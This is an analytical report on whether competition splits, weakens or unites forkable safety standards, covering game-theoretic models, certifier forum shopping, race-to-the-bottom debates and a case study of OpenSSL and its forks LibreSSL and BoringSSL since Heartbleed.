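# Safety standards that anyone can fork: whether competition splits, weakens or unites them

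## What a fork is, and when competition splits or unites a standard

A fork is a copy of a program or specification that someone develops separately from the original. Programmers routinely fork software under open source licences, which let anyone copy, change and pass on a program's code. Some technical standards, including security and safety standards, carry a similar freedom. People who are unhappy with whoever runs such a standard can continue with their own copy, and the people in charge may behave better because they know this. But a company that finds a safety rule expensive can also make a copy without it. Which of these happens, and when, is a practical question for internet security, mobile phones and now AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user with little supervision.

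In *Antitrust, Intellectual Property and Standard-Setting Organizations*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley defines a standard as a set of technical specifications that provides, or aims to provide, a common design for a product or process. One of his examples is the electrical plug. American plugs and outlets follow a single standard for voltage and shape, so a lamp from any shop works in any house.

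In the plug example, the specification is the written part of the standard, the drawings and numbers that a plug must match. An implementation is something made to the specification, such as a particular factory's plug or, in software, a program. One specification can have many implementations from rival firms. The steward is the person, company or body that decides what goes into the original version, which for plugs is the committee that keeps the drawings. Capture is control of a standard by a few parties who steer it to their own advantage. Two plug makers would capture the standard if they packed the committee and wrote their own patented pin into the drawings. A network effect is the gain that each user gets when more people use the same standard.

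### Forking code and forking rules

A plug factory that copies a rival's production method and changes it has forked an implementation. Its plugs may be cheaper or sturdier, but they still match the drawings. A factory that copies the drawings and changes them has forked the specification, so anyone who follows the new version follows different rules. In software, these are forks of code and forks of rules. Buyers can still test a product built from forked code against the old rules, but a fork of the rules gives "compliant" two meanings, one for each version.

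A fork can change a standard's rules without breaking anything a user would notice. Suppose a plug standard requires thick cable insulation and a fork allows thin insulation. The plug still fits every socket, the maker saves money, and the neighbours bear part of the added fire risk. By contrast, users would notice a new pin shape the first time they tried to plug in a lamp. Standards contain rules that make products work together and rules that make them safe, and economists have mostly studied the first kind.

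### A game with two players

Many markets never "tip" towards one standard, although in the standard economic account network effects push them to. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, use a simple game to explain why. Two players each choose between two technologies, and each has a favourite. A player that chooses its favourite receives a private benefit, b, which might be licence income from patents, a head start in development or the chance to keep using what it has already built. If both players choose the same technology, each also receives a coordination benefit, c. The private benefit is always positive, but the coordination benefit can be negative because a firm with a large captive user base loses something when rivals' products can connect to its own.

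The payoffs look like this, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 chooses technology 1 | Player 2 chooses technology 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses technology 1** | b₁ + c₁, c₂ | b₁, b₂ |
| **Player 1 chooses technology 2** | 0, 0 | c₁, b₂ + c₂ |

What the players do depends on the sign of c and on its size relative to b.

In the first case, player 1 wants compatibility (its c is positive) and player 2 wants to avoid it (its c is negative). If b is larger than the size of c for both, each chooses its own technology whatever the other does. The result is a stable fork, a split that both sides prefer to compatibility on the other's terms. With b = 3 and c = 1, player 1 earns 3 on its own and would earn only 1 by joining player 2. Simcoe and Watson give the operating system Unix as an example. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1970s and licensed the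 code cheaply, programmers at Berkeley built their own branch, and both branches lasted. The Berkeley fork was arguably beneficial, since academics there kept improving a system that AT&T had nearly abandoned.

If b is smaller than the size of c, the same disagreement produces a contested fork. Player 1 wants to match, player 2 wants to differ, and both care more about that than about which technology they use. Whenever player 1 catches up, player 2 gains by moving away, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. With b = 1 and coordination benefits of 4 and −4, the two match about 53% of the time, more often on player 2's technology than on player 1's.

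The chat services of the late 1990s behaved much like this, and the browser wars of the same decade had the same structure. AOL ran the largest chat service, Microsoft and others built programs that connected to it, and AOL blocked them, so compatibility came and went. Change came from outside. In 2001, as a condition of AOL's merger with Time Warner, the US Federal Communications Commission required AOL to open its directory of online users to rivals before offering advanced services such as video. New kinds of messaging later overtook the old services.

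Fragmentation, in Simcoe and Watson's sense, is a different problem. Here c is positive for both players and larger than b. Everybody wants one standard, and each pushes its own. Two of the equilibria are sensible, with both players on technology 1 or both on technology 2. The third is a mixed one, and it is easy to work out. Suppose player 2 chooses its own technology with probability q. Player 1 then expects b + (1 − q)c from holding out and qc from giving way. The two are equal when

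q = (b + c) / 2c

and by symmetry player 1 holds out with the same probability. Put in b = 1 and c = 4. Each side holds out with probability 5/8. They agree only when one holds out and the other gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%. In another 39% of cases both hold out. In the remaining 14% each politely switches to the other's technology and they miss each other. Now raise the private benefit to 3 and leave c at 4. Each side holds out with probability 7/8, and the chance of agreement falls to about 22%.

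This is wasteful for both players. A player who gives way and gets agreement earns 4, while the mixed equilibrium is worth (b + c)/2 to each, which is 2.5 in one example and 3.5 in the other. Simcoe and Watson think that talking is usually enough to avoid this outcome when b is small. Talks can fail, though, when b rests on money already spent.

Their main case is the 56K modem, which connected home computers to the internet by telephone. Two incompatible designs reached the market in early 1997, one from US Robotics and one from a group around Rockwell. By October just over half of internet providers had upgraded, but none of the big ones had. In February 1998 the International Telecommunication Union announced a consensus on a design that combined the two, much earlier than it had forecast. Sales picked up after formal approval in September.

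Splintering has the same payoffs as fragmentation but more players, who get the coordination benefit only if they all choose the same technology. A player who switches while everyone else keeps their own technology gives up b and gains nothing, so no player can end the split alone, even though all would gain from ending it. American railways had at least 23 track gauges in the 1860s, mostly because builders had chosen independently, but by the 1880s two remained. In May and June 1886 the Southern railways converted roughly 13,000 miles of track to match the North, which they managed because a cartel of Southern carriers coordinated the switch.

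An organisation strong enough to unite a standard may also be able to capture it. The cartel kept the gains from the conversion. According to estimates that Simcoe and Watson cite, freight prices hardly moved afterwards, whereas under competition they would have fallen by about 10%.

### What the game leaves out

This game includes only the welfare of its players. That is reasonable for track gauges and modems, where the costs of a split fall largely on the firms and their customers. But a safety rule costs the firm that adopts it and protects, at least partly, people who never deal with that firm. The game can include the cost of compliance, since avoiding it is one more private benefit of choosing a weaker technology, but it leaves out the protection of outsiders.

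A simple inequality makes the consequence visible. It is an illustration, and neither Simcoe and Watson nor any other published model stands behind it. Let s be the cost that a firm saves by moving from a strict version of a standard to a weaker one. Let k be the value of the compatibility it loses by moving, and m the value of the market access it loses. The firm moves when

s > k + m

The harm to others, h, does not appear.

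Take s = 5, k = 2 and h = 20, and suppose for now that nobody controls access to users, so m = 0. The firm moves because s is greater than k, which leaves it 3 better off and other people 20 worse off. It would still move if the harm were 200.

The next case adds a gatekeeper, a party whose approval a product needs in order to reach users, such as a browser maker or an app store. This gatekeeper admits only products that pass a conformance test, which a product must pass before it may use a standard's name or enter a market. The test follows the strict version. Exclusion would cost the firm 10, so leaving would now gain it 5 and lose it 12. The firm stays to keep its sales, and h still plays no part in its decision. In this example, a gatekeeper that could withhold more than 3 would be enough to make the firm stay.

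For the thin insulation, k is zero because the plug still fits. Network effects preserve the pin shape but not the insulation, so keeping firms on the strict version depends entirely on m. That requires a lot of gatekeepers, who have their own interests. A gatekeeper that profits from the weaker version can allow it, and one that prefers the weaker version can insist on it, which makes m negative and pushes firms out of the strict version. A law or contract can serve the same purpose as a well-meaning gatekeeper by setting a floor, a minimum requirement that every version must meet.

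The inequality is crude. Some buyers will pay extra for the strict version, and a firm may fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Each of these lowers the net saving, and some make the firm bear part of h. The size of that part varies from case to case and has to be measured.

### The threat of leaving

The hopeful view of forking goes back to an idea in the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"), and a believable threat to leave gives complaints more weight. But Hirschman also pointed out that where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained loudest.

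A fork is a powerful kind of exit because the people who leave take a full copy with them. Karl Fogel, in *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of a guide to running free software projects, compares a project's leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the whole territory and move to the copy. Such a ruler would have to govern by consent. Fogel holds that forks are very rare and that most of their influence comes from the possibility of one, because leaders compromise to avoid it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since a successful threat leaves no fork to count. Testing it requires looking at leaders' concessions and at what else might explain them.

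It is less clear whether the argument carries over from code to rules. Peterson, who wrote *Governance without rules* (2019) as a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, accepts it for open source projects but largely rejects it for industry standards. Adoption of a standard depends partly on the credibility of the body that publishes it, and dissenters cannot take that credibility with them. The licences on standards documents often restrict forking too, and the web's standards bodies have quarrelled over the right to fork the HTML specification. Peterson explains the slow, formal procedures of standards bodies as a substitute for the missing threat of a fork. A steward can also block forks by contract, as Google did with the anti-forking terms in its Android licences.

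### Choosing one's own examiner

Firms that leave a standard choose where to go next. Lerner and Tirole (2006) study that choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, the owner of a technology, called the sponsor, needs a certifier to endorse it. Certifiers range from those that care mostly about users to those that care a good deal about the sponsor. The sponsor picks one and decides what concessions to offer users, such as free use of its patents. The certifier then learns how good the technology is and either endorses it or refuses. Users cannot see the quality, but they know how lenient the certifier is, and they adopt the technology only if those endorsed by that certifier are worth having on average.

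Say, with invented numbers and leaving concessions aside, that a technology has a known drawback worth −4 to users and a hidden quality that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. A certifier that cared only about users would endorse it when the hidden quality was above +4, which is 30% of the time. A more lenient certifier that endorses anything above −2 would do so 60% of the time. Users who know this cut-off can work out that the average hidden quality of an endorsed technology is +4, which just cancels the drawback, so they still adopt it. If the certifier were any more lenient, the average would drop below +4 and users would stop adopting, making the endorsement worthless. The sponsor therefore goes to the certifier with the cut-off at −2, the most lenient one that users still believe. Half of the technologies this certifier endorses have a hidden quality below +4 and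 so leave their users worse off.

The model predicts limits to leniency as well as leniency itself. The sponsor of a weak proposal needs a tougher certifier and must make larger concessions, because nobody would believe a friendly certifier. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole make the related point in *Certifying New Technologies* that a standards body can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) provides some evidence. In data on nearly 60 such bodies, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found that the sponsor-friendly ones demanded fewer concessions. They also found friendlier bodies in more mature technical fields, where they expected proposals to be more attractive. The concessions in their data concern patents and licensing, so the results apply to safety only by analogy.

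Two features of the theory matter a great deal for standards that anyone can fork. First, its basic version assumes free entry, so that a certifier exists for every degree of leniency. Where few bodies compete, Chiao and colleagues expected a looser link between friendliness and concessions, and they found one in their data. A forkable specification brings conditions closer to free entry, because a sponsor who finds no suitable body can copy the document and start one. Second, the theory relies on users to discipline the certifier, but users judge a technology by what it does for them. A certifier can keep their trust indefinitely if it is strict about whether the plug fits but lax about the fire risk to neighbours.

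Competition between firms can also favour harder tests. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) extends the model to two firms, each of which commits to a pass-or-fail test before it knows how good its product is. A buyer sees how hard both tests were and who passed, then takes one product. Passing an easy test does little to persuade the buyer when the rival may have passed a harder one. In equilibrium the firms vary the difficulty around a test that half of all products would fail, and the buyer ends up with the worse product about 23% of the time, compared with 25% when both firms use one identical test. If anything, the firms choose hard tests too often, since removing roughly the hardest fifth of tests helps the buyer a little. The result depends on the buyer comparing the firms, understanding the tests and wanting the quality they measure.

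### Races down and races up

Political scientists have debated the same choice between jurisdictions. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, trace the scholarly idea of a "race to the bottom" to American company law. A company may register in one US state and do business in all of them, so states relaxed their rules to compete for registration revenue. Delaware won with rules that suited managers. Critics of globalisation expected countries to relax their labour and environmental laws in the same way.

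The research mostly did not support them. The studies that Vogel and Kagan review found that compliance costs were modest for most firms and that environmental rules had little influence on where firms located. In the inequality, this means that s was small. Vogel and Kagan add that governments may still have held back from stricter rules for fear of losing business, an effect that is hard to measure.

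Vogel had earlier described an opposite pattern, the "California effect". A large, rich market sets strict rules for the goods sold in it, and foreign producers comply in order to sell there. Once they have paid for the change, they prefer to make only one version and want their competitors at home to bear the same cost, so they press their own government to adopt the strict rule. Here the large market is the gatekeeper and makes m large. Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the effect likely: the rule concerns the product itself, the strict market is large relative to the other, the change costs little compared with the value of access to the strict market, and a country's main export market is much stricter than the country itself.

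The condition about products matters a great deal, as an example from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf shows. An importer can't tell steel made in a furnace with high sulphur emissions from steel made with the best controls, and has little reason to try. Within the European Union, product rules tended to rise towards the level of the greener members, while rules on production often settled near the lowest common denominator. Many AI safety rules concern how a developer tests and supervises a system before release, so they are more like rules on production than rules on products.

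Finance is an even closer parallel. Vogel and Kagan summarise work by Beth Simmons on what happened after dominant financial centres tightened their rules. Other countries copied strict capital requirements for banks because these helped them attract money. They had no such reason to copy rules against money laundering, and some could gain by staying lax while the large centres suffered the harm. Those rules spread because the large centres pushed them through international institutions.

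Later evidence on the California effect is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports that developing countries exporting vehicles and parts to stricter markets tend to have stricter emission standards themselves, which is consistent with the effect. For labour rights, Greenhill and co-authors found that a country's trading partners matter more than how much it trades. That counts against a strict distinction between product and process standards, because a worker's right to organise doesn't change the shirt they make. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. Their measure covers pollution control in general, for which the theory predicts a weaker effect than for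 cars.

### Three questions for each case

We can't predict from theory alone whether competition will split, weaken or unite a forkable safety standard. The outcome depends on how much a weaker version saves, how much compatibility is at stake, and who controls access to users and what those gatekeepers want. This report compares nine cases by asking the same three questions about each.

1. Did the standard split? If it did, the kind of split matters, because a contested fork and a case of fragmentation call for different remedies.
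2. Was the new version stricter or weaker? A version can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, so the answer has to name the rule that changed and the people whom it protected.
3. Did the possibility of forking restrain whoever controlled the original? A fork that went ahead is easy to see. A steward who gave way to avoid one is harder to identify, and the best evidence is a concession that came after a credible threat to leave and that no law, customer or gatekeeper had already forced.

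## OpenSSL and its forks after Heartbleed

When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the server follow a specification called TLS (Transport Layer Security), which sets out how they agree on secret keys and encrypt what they send. Most programmers use a library, a collection of ready-made functions, rather than write their own code for this, and the most widely used library is OpenSSL. Its licence allows anyone to fork it, and in the summer of 2014 two groups released forks three weeks apart.

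Both groups forked OpenSSL's code but kept to the same TLS specification, so a browser built on one library can talk to a server built on another, and the user can't tell the difference. Neither group was trying to escape a safety rule. The case can show whether rival implementations of the same rules make users safer and whether they keep OpenSSL's developers vigilant.

### Heartbleed and the two forks

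On 7 April 2014 OpenSSL's developers announced and patched a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. TLS has an optional "heartbeat" message that lets one side check that the other is still there. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL's code did not check that the stated length matched the data. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of about 64,000 bytes, and get back whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or the server's private key. The error had been in released versions since March 2012. *You Really Shouldn’t Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) reports that up to 66% of all websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public.

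Heartbleed was caused by a missing length check, an ordinary programming mistake, and the cryptography itself was sound. Memory-handling mistakes like this are more common in cryptographic libraries than flaws in the cryptography. Blessing and colleagues collected 312 flaws published between 2010 and 2020 in eight such libraries and found that 37% concerned memory handling, while about 27% concerned cryptography.

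The OpenBSD project, which develops a free, security-focused operating system, started LibreSSL after a disagreement over how OpenSSL managed memory. Its developers kept OpenSSL's API, the set of functions that other programs call, so that existing programs could use LibreSSL without changes. Between April and July 2014 they cut roughly 60,000 of about 269,000 lines of code. Much of the deleted code supported unusual operating systems and compilers, and some supported obsolete protocols such as SSLv2, a 1990s predecessor of TLS.

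Google's fork, BoringSSL, went much further. *BoringSSL* (2015), a post on the Google engineer Adam Langley's blog, ImperialViolet, describes how he started with an empty directory and went through OpenSSL function by function, tidying, documenting or discarding each one. He kept only the code for TLS connections and certificates largely intact. Some OpenSSL functions returned one, zero or minus one, and a programmer who forgot about minus one could mistake a failure for a success. Langley changed many of these to return only one or zero. The team also modified a second TLS library to send malformed messages, and used it to build 1,139 tests of BoringSSL's TLS code.

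Google gained convenience as well as safety from BoringSSL. Changing its TLS code had meant several days of juggling patches, but by October 2015 Chromium, Android and Google's servers all shared one library. In exchange, Langley's team stopped promising outsiders that the library's functions would stay the same. *Using BoringSSL* records that Amazon Web Services later built its own library, AWS-LC, on BoringSSL, which was itself a fork of OpenSSL.

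Both 2014 forks were stricter than OpenSSL about old protocols and risky code. That is unsurprising, because Google and OpenBSD run the code they write, and a second Heartbleed would have hit Google's own servers. The maker of the thin plug insulation saved money by putting the neighbours at risk, whereas Google and OpenBSD would have suffered a good part of the harm from a weak fork themselves.

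### How many flaws the forks removed

Cutting code should remove flaws, and Blessing and colleagues used the forks to test this. They took the 59 flaws that were already in OpenSSL when its developers patched Heartbleed but that nobody discovered until after LibreSSL's release on 11 July 2014. To find out whether the faulty code was still in LibreSSL and BoringSSL on that date, they read both projects' change records, advisories and bug reports, and LibreSSL's mailing list. About a third of the flaws appeared in none of these sources, so for those they compared the source code directly.

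Nobody knew about the 59 flaws when the developers chose what to cut, so the count measures the effect of those cuts, excluding any later patches.

LibreSSL's developers had cut 22% of the code, and 15 of the 59 flaws (25%) had gone with it. BoringSSL's developers had cut 70%, and 24 flaws (41%) had gone. Blessing and colleagues call this a linear correspondence between code removed and flaws removed, but two forks are too few to establish one, and the numbers don't fit it well. If the flaws had been spread evenly through the code, the cuts would have removed about 13 and 41. LibreSSL did slightly better and BoringSSL much worse. BoringSSL probably did worse because Google kept the code for connections and certificates, which everybody uses and where researchers look hardest for flaws. Some of the 24 flaws may also have gone because Langley's team rewrote functions rather than deleting them.

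The study did not count flaws that the forks' developers added later. The forks also grew over time, and by 2020 LibreSSL was roughly as large as OpenSSL had been at the time of Heartbleed.

Simply comparing how many flaws each library has on record is nearly useless for judging the forks. The US National Vulnerability Database lists 153 for OpenSSL between 2010 and 2020, 6 for LibreSSL and 1 for BoringSSL, but the forks existed for only about six of those eleven years. More seriously, the database depends on what developers choose to report. Many rarely report anything, whereas OpenSSL's developers keep a detailed public list. By the study's manual count, 44 of the 59 flaws were still in LibreSSL in July 2014 and 35 were still in BoringSSL, far more than the database shows for either fork over its whole life.

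### BoringSSL's record in 2026

On 9 June 2026 OpenSSL published an advisory on 18 flaws. BoringSSL's developers respond to OpenSSL's advisories with tables of their own, and in the June table BoringSSL was unaffected by all 18. This is how the reasons divide, by the severity that OpenSSL assigned:

| Why the flaw did not affect BoringSSL | High | Moderate | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's developers introduced it after the fork | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
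| BoringSSL's developers removed the code at the fork | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| BoringSSL's developers had already fixed it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 11 later flaws are weak evidence that Google's team writes safer code. Two of the four moderate ones are in OpenSSL's code for QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. Google keeps its own QUIC code in separate software, so a flaw there would not be counted as a BoringSSL flaw. BoringSSL's developers have also added code since 2014, and a table of OpenSSL's flaws leaves out any mistakes in that code.

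All five flaws in removed code concern CMS and PKCS#7, two related formats that secure email uses for signed and encrypted messages. They include the only high-severity flaw of the 18. Langley never copied this code because Google didn't need it, so BoringSSL's users were never exposed to these flaws. Programs that handle secure email still need such code from somewhere, so Google's decision to leave it out doesn't protect their users.

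The two independent fixes are more impressive, though both flaws were of low severity. One flaw involved the code that reads ASN.1, the format used for certificates. BoringSSL's developers judged OpenSSL's ASN.1 reader especially risky from the start, so they wrote a simpler one and gradually moved to it. In 2017 they limited the size of the input that the old reader would accept, which blocked a flaw that OpenSSL disclosed only in 2026.

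Other advisories in 2026 followed the same pattern. None of the 12 flaws disclosed in January affected BoringSSL (2026). Several arose from a data structure that the two libraries share, so BoringSSL's developers checked every place where their library uses it and found no error. April's table, also from BoringSSL (2026), includes a flaw in certificate code that the developers had removed in November 2023, so they were still pruning code long after the fork.

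BoringSSL has still had serious flaws. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2023) covers eight flaws, and BoringSSL shared the only one that OpenSSL rated high. An attacker could exploit it only if a program had turned on checks against lists of revoked certificates, which were off by default, and only if the attacker controlled both the certificate and the list. The same advisory prompted Google's team to recheck its defences against timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret from how long a calculation takes. Compilers, which turn source code into a running program, had been undoing some of those defences, though the team knew of no practical attack that used this. After a report in October 2025 about the code that reads private keys, a BoringSSL developer replied that nobody at BoringSSL had ever claimed to have no timing leaks.

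New flaws kept turning up in OpenSSL through the autumn of 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, reported about a dozen patches at the end of September. On 1 December, version 4.1.1 fixed another 16 flaws, three of them of moderate severity, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). One of the three could let an attacker impersonate a server when the connection uses Encrypted Client Hello, a new TLS feature. Another five of the 16 were in the QUIC code. Hansteen (2026), in *LibreSSL 4.3.5 and 4.4.1 released*, reports that LibreSSL also needed a security fix, for a flaw in renegotiation. BoringSSL's developers had almost entirely dropped that old TLS feature by 2015.

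Google's fork seems to have made its own users safer, partly because it was better engineered and partly because Google needed less from it. The tables don't show how much each contributed. Langley wrote in 2015 that BoringSSL and OpenSSL could not really be compared, because Google had far fewer systems to support and could change the programs that called BoringSSL.

### Fixes that do not travel

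When a project splits, each fork has to find or fix the flaws in the shared code separately. The ASN.1 flaw of 2026 had been harmless in BoringSSL for nine years, and the other independent fix dates from 2018. Anyone could see both changes in BoringSSL's public code, and an attacker who compared it with OpenSSL's could have used Google's fixes to find weak points in OpenSSL.

A fix published by one team sometimes fails to protect the other's library, even when the two teams discuss it. In 2018 BoringSSL's developers dealt with a timing leak in the arithmetic code that both libraries had inherited, and described their approach to OpenSSL's developers. In February 2023 OpenSSL published an advisory about an attack on RSA encryption that exploited the same leak.

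Part of the reason was a lack of time. In June 2016 somebody complained on OpenSSL's developer list that OpenSSL and LibreSSL seemed to ignore bugs that BoringSSL's developers had fixed. The reply was "We don't have the time to follow other forks, basically."

Many fixes did pass between the projects. eWeek's *OpenSSL Patches for Boring Certificate Risk* credits Langley and his colleague David Benjamin with reporting a flaw in 2015 that would have let the holder of an ordinary certificate issue false ones for other sites. In 2022 a specially made certificate could send OpenSSL into an endless loop. *Fix possible infinite loop in BN_mod_sqrt()* (Mraz, 2022), OpenSSL's repair, was based on a patch by Benjamin. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2022) explains that BoringSSL had the same bug, but that a certificate could not trigger it there. Google's team also found the high-severity flaw of 2023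 and reported it to OpenSSL. All three cases relied on people at Google choosing to tell OpenSSL, and a fork without that goodwill, or without Google's resources, would have passed on less.

Keeping track of problems in OpenSSL is continuing work for a fork. The archive of BoringSSL's *Security Advisories* held 55 advisories by June 2026, going back to May 2016, and most were written to explain whether a problem in OpenSSL matters to BoringSSL.

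### Why Linux distributions went back to OpenSSL

Google could adapt its own programs to BoringSSL. Linux distributions could not do the same, because they bundle Linux with thousands of programs written by other people. LibreSSL should have suited them, since its developers had kept OpenSSL's API.

Alpine Linux switched from OpenSSL to LibreSSL in October 2016. In *Alpine edge has switched to libressl*, Copa (2016) justified the switch by saying that OpenSSL's developers were trying to fix broken code while LibreSSL's had removed it. Just over two years later, Copa (2019) announced the return to OpenSSL in *Alpine Linux 3.9.0 Released*. Gentoo, which had offered LibreSSL as an option, stopped supporting it in February 2021. Void Linux followed in March.

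Gentoo and Void gave nearly identical reasons for dropping LibreSSL. Most programmers write for OpenSSL and test with it. According to Górny's *LibreSSL support discontinued* (2021), the problems first came from programs that relied on old and insecure OpenSSL functions, and later from functions that OpenSSL had added and LibreSSL lacked, although LibreSSL declared itself compatible with the newer versions. The distributions had to patch each affected program themselves. The developers of Qt, a widely used toolkit for graphical software, refused such patches, so Gentoo would have had to maintain its own indefinitely. According to Void Linux's *Switching back to OpenSSL* (2021), Void had to build the private-network program OpenVPN on a different library after users reported failed connections.

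Having to patch other programs by hand made these systems less secure in some respects, even if the library itself was safer. Górny writes that the patching often delayed security fixes, and that serious faults had slipped through and broken production systems. Void's team had avoided such accidents, as far as it knew, but considered the patching risky because a mistake could create a new security hole.

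The patching burden also grew each time a distribution dropped LibreSSL. Void's team noted that most of the others had already done so, which left fewer people to share the work. In the previous section's inequality, this means that k, the value of the compatibility a firm gives up by moving, was large and rising. The need for compatibility kept distributions on OpenSSL even though TLS worked the same way in both libraries. This network effect came from programmers writing for the same API and was invisible to web users.

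Górny wrote in the notice that OpenSSL's development had sped up and that the original reasons for the fork no longer applied. Górny considered libtls, a set of functions designed to be hard to misuse, the only remaining benefit of LibreSSL. Gentoo and Void both found ways to provide libtls without the rest of LibreSSL.

BoringSSL avoided most of this because its users ship their own copies inside their programs. On its *BoringSSL* page, Google warns outsiders not to depend on the library, since its functions may change at any time. Cloudflare, Apple and others use it anyway. Wilk (2022), writing for the team behind Envoy, a program that directs traffic between servers, told users in *No BoringSSL impact from OpenSSL security update, May 3rd, 2022* that four new OpenSSL flaws were all in code that BoringSSL does not include.

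The two-player game fits only part of this. BoringSSL comes close to a stable fork, since Google valued its own design more than compatibility. LibreSSL's developers did want compatibility, so they had to keep up with changes to OpenSSL's API. But OpenSSL's developers made those changes for their own reasons, not to avoid compatibility, as AOL did with Microsoft.

### The complaint from Python's cryptography library

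Nearly every Python program that uses encryption relies on one library, pyca/cryptography. Trail of Bits' *Shipping post-quantum cryptography to Python* (2026) counts 1.2 billion downloads of it in a single month. The library relies on OpenSSL for its basic algorithms, and the library's maintainers have been among OpenSSL's best-informed critics.

Kehrer and Gaynor (2026), in *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography*, look back on 12 years of that dependence. They write that OpenSSL was badly under-maintained before Heartbleed and improved a great deal afterwards, with proper code review, automated tests and a more mature release process. Version 3 came out in 2021, and they consider it slower and more complicated than its predecessor, with too little progress on testing. They say the forks improved over the same period.

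Some of their evidence is easy to check. Loading one common kind of public key became five to eight times slower between versions 1.1.1 and 3.0.7, and was still three times slower after later improvements. A basic operation in ML-KEM, a new method designed to resist quantum computers, takes 37 lines of code with OpenSSL and 19 with BoringSSL. Version 3.0.4 contained a critical memory error that OpenSSL's own automatic tests had caught, but only on machines with a certain type of processor, and the developers apparently dismissed the failures as random. Kehrer and Gaynor add that many of their concerns overlap with those of HAProxy's developers, who make software for spreading web traffic across servers and had published their own comparison of TLS libraries.

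These critics have a particular set of needs. A comment on the Linux news site LWN by pizza (2026), *Awesome article, some return from the field*, also points out that much of the work on OpenSSL between version 3.0.0, in September 2021, and version 3.5.0, in April 2025, went into performance.

In January 2026 Kehrer and Gaynor announced that they would no longer hold back new features because OpenSSL lacked them. They expected to offer ML-KEM and the related signature method ML-DSA only with the forks. They would also look into replacing the copy of OpenSSL that most of their users download as part of the library and, if that worked, would consider dropping OpenSSL altogether. They advised anyone who wanted to avoid this to help improve OpenSSL.

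OpenSSL does not appear to have published a formal reply to the January statement, which grew out of a talk at OpenSSL's own conference in October 2025. PyCA, the group that maintains the Python library, then partly reversed its position by offering ML-KEM and ML-DSA in version 48 with OpenSSL 3.5.0 and later as well as with the forks. OpenSSL had released version 3.5.0 nine months before the statement, so this was PyCA's change of mind rather than a concession from OpenSSL. In June 2026 the library's ready-made packages still contained OpenSSL. Vulners' *GHSA-537C-GMF6-5CCF Vulnerable OpenSSL included in cryptography wheels* reproduces an advisory that warned users to update them because of OpenSSL's advisory of 9 June, which did not affect BoringSSL.

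### Did the forks discipline OpenSSL?

OpenSSL's developers clearly did better after 2014, but several possible causes came at about the same time. Heartbleed brought public embarrassment and close scrutiny of the code, followed by money and more staff. Google paid for some of the recovery while it was building a rival. Langley mentions that Google employed three members of the OpenSSL team and contributed through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected but essential open source software.

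There is little direct evidence that the forks pushed OpenSSL to change. In 2015 Langley noticed that OpenSSL's developers had begun to use safer reading functions similar to BoringSSL's, but he did not know whether they had copied them. They also rewrote the code that chooses a TLS version in a similar way to Google's team. Even if they copied both changes, they could have done so because the ideas were good, not because they felt threatened by the forks. Judging by the mailing-list reply of 2016, they do not seem to have been watching their rivals.

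The period after 2021 is more informative, because the shock of Heartbleed had faded by then but the forks and the funding remained. If Kehrer and Gaynor are right, OpenSSL's quality fell anyway. They also reject the usual excuse of underfunding, because OpenSSL's two organisations employ more software engineers than work full-time on either BoringSSL or LibreSSL. On their account, neither the forks nor a healthy budget was enough to maintain quality. This evidence comes mainly from two critics, and OpenSSL's paying customers may judge the software differently. The OpenSSL Corporation, which sells support, reported that 86% of customers renewed in 2025. It also listed validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic products, among the year's achievements, though buyers vary widely in how much they value this validation.

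A smaller dispute in March 2026 supports the same conclusion. OpenSSL's developers declined to issue a new release for a flaw they rated low-severity, because they had never done so for such a flaw and thought it would confuse users. Dimitri Ledkov, who distributes OpenSSL, objected that automatic scanners would flag the unfixed versions, which would take up thousands of hours of engineers' time. Ledkov then published patched versions under the name openssl-stable, as the OpenSSL mailing list (2026) shows. The fork solved the immediate problem for anyone willing to use it, but it is not known to have changed OpenSSL's policy.

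Hirschman's account of exit helps explain why the pressure was so weak. Google and Amazon had the engineers to maintain their own libraries, so they left, and could then no longer threaten to leave. The Linux distributions stayed or came back because compatibility tied them to OpenSSL. After Alpine, Gentoo and Void had tried to leave and given up, a threat from another distribution would not have been very believable. Google softened the loss to OpenSSL by continuing to report flaws and pay developers, but it did not make this help conditional on any concession.

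Python's library is the most serious exception. It has a huge number of users, and its maintainers have already replaced much of what they once took from OpenSSL with their own code in Rust, a language that rules out most memory errors. They could leave OpenSSL without too much difficulty but have not yet done so, so their threat to leave should be at its most effective. If OpenSSL's developers now simplify the parts that Kehrer and Gaynor criticised, without another Heartbleed to force them, that would be better evidence that the threat of losing users disciplines them than anything in the previous 12 years.

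## Enterprise Transport Security: a weaker version of TLS 1.3

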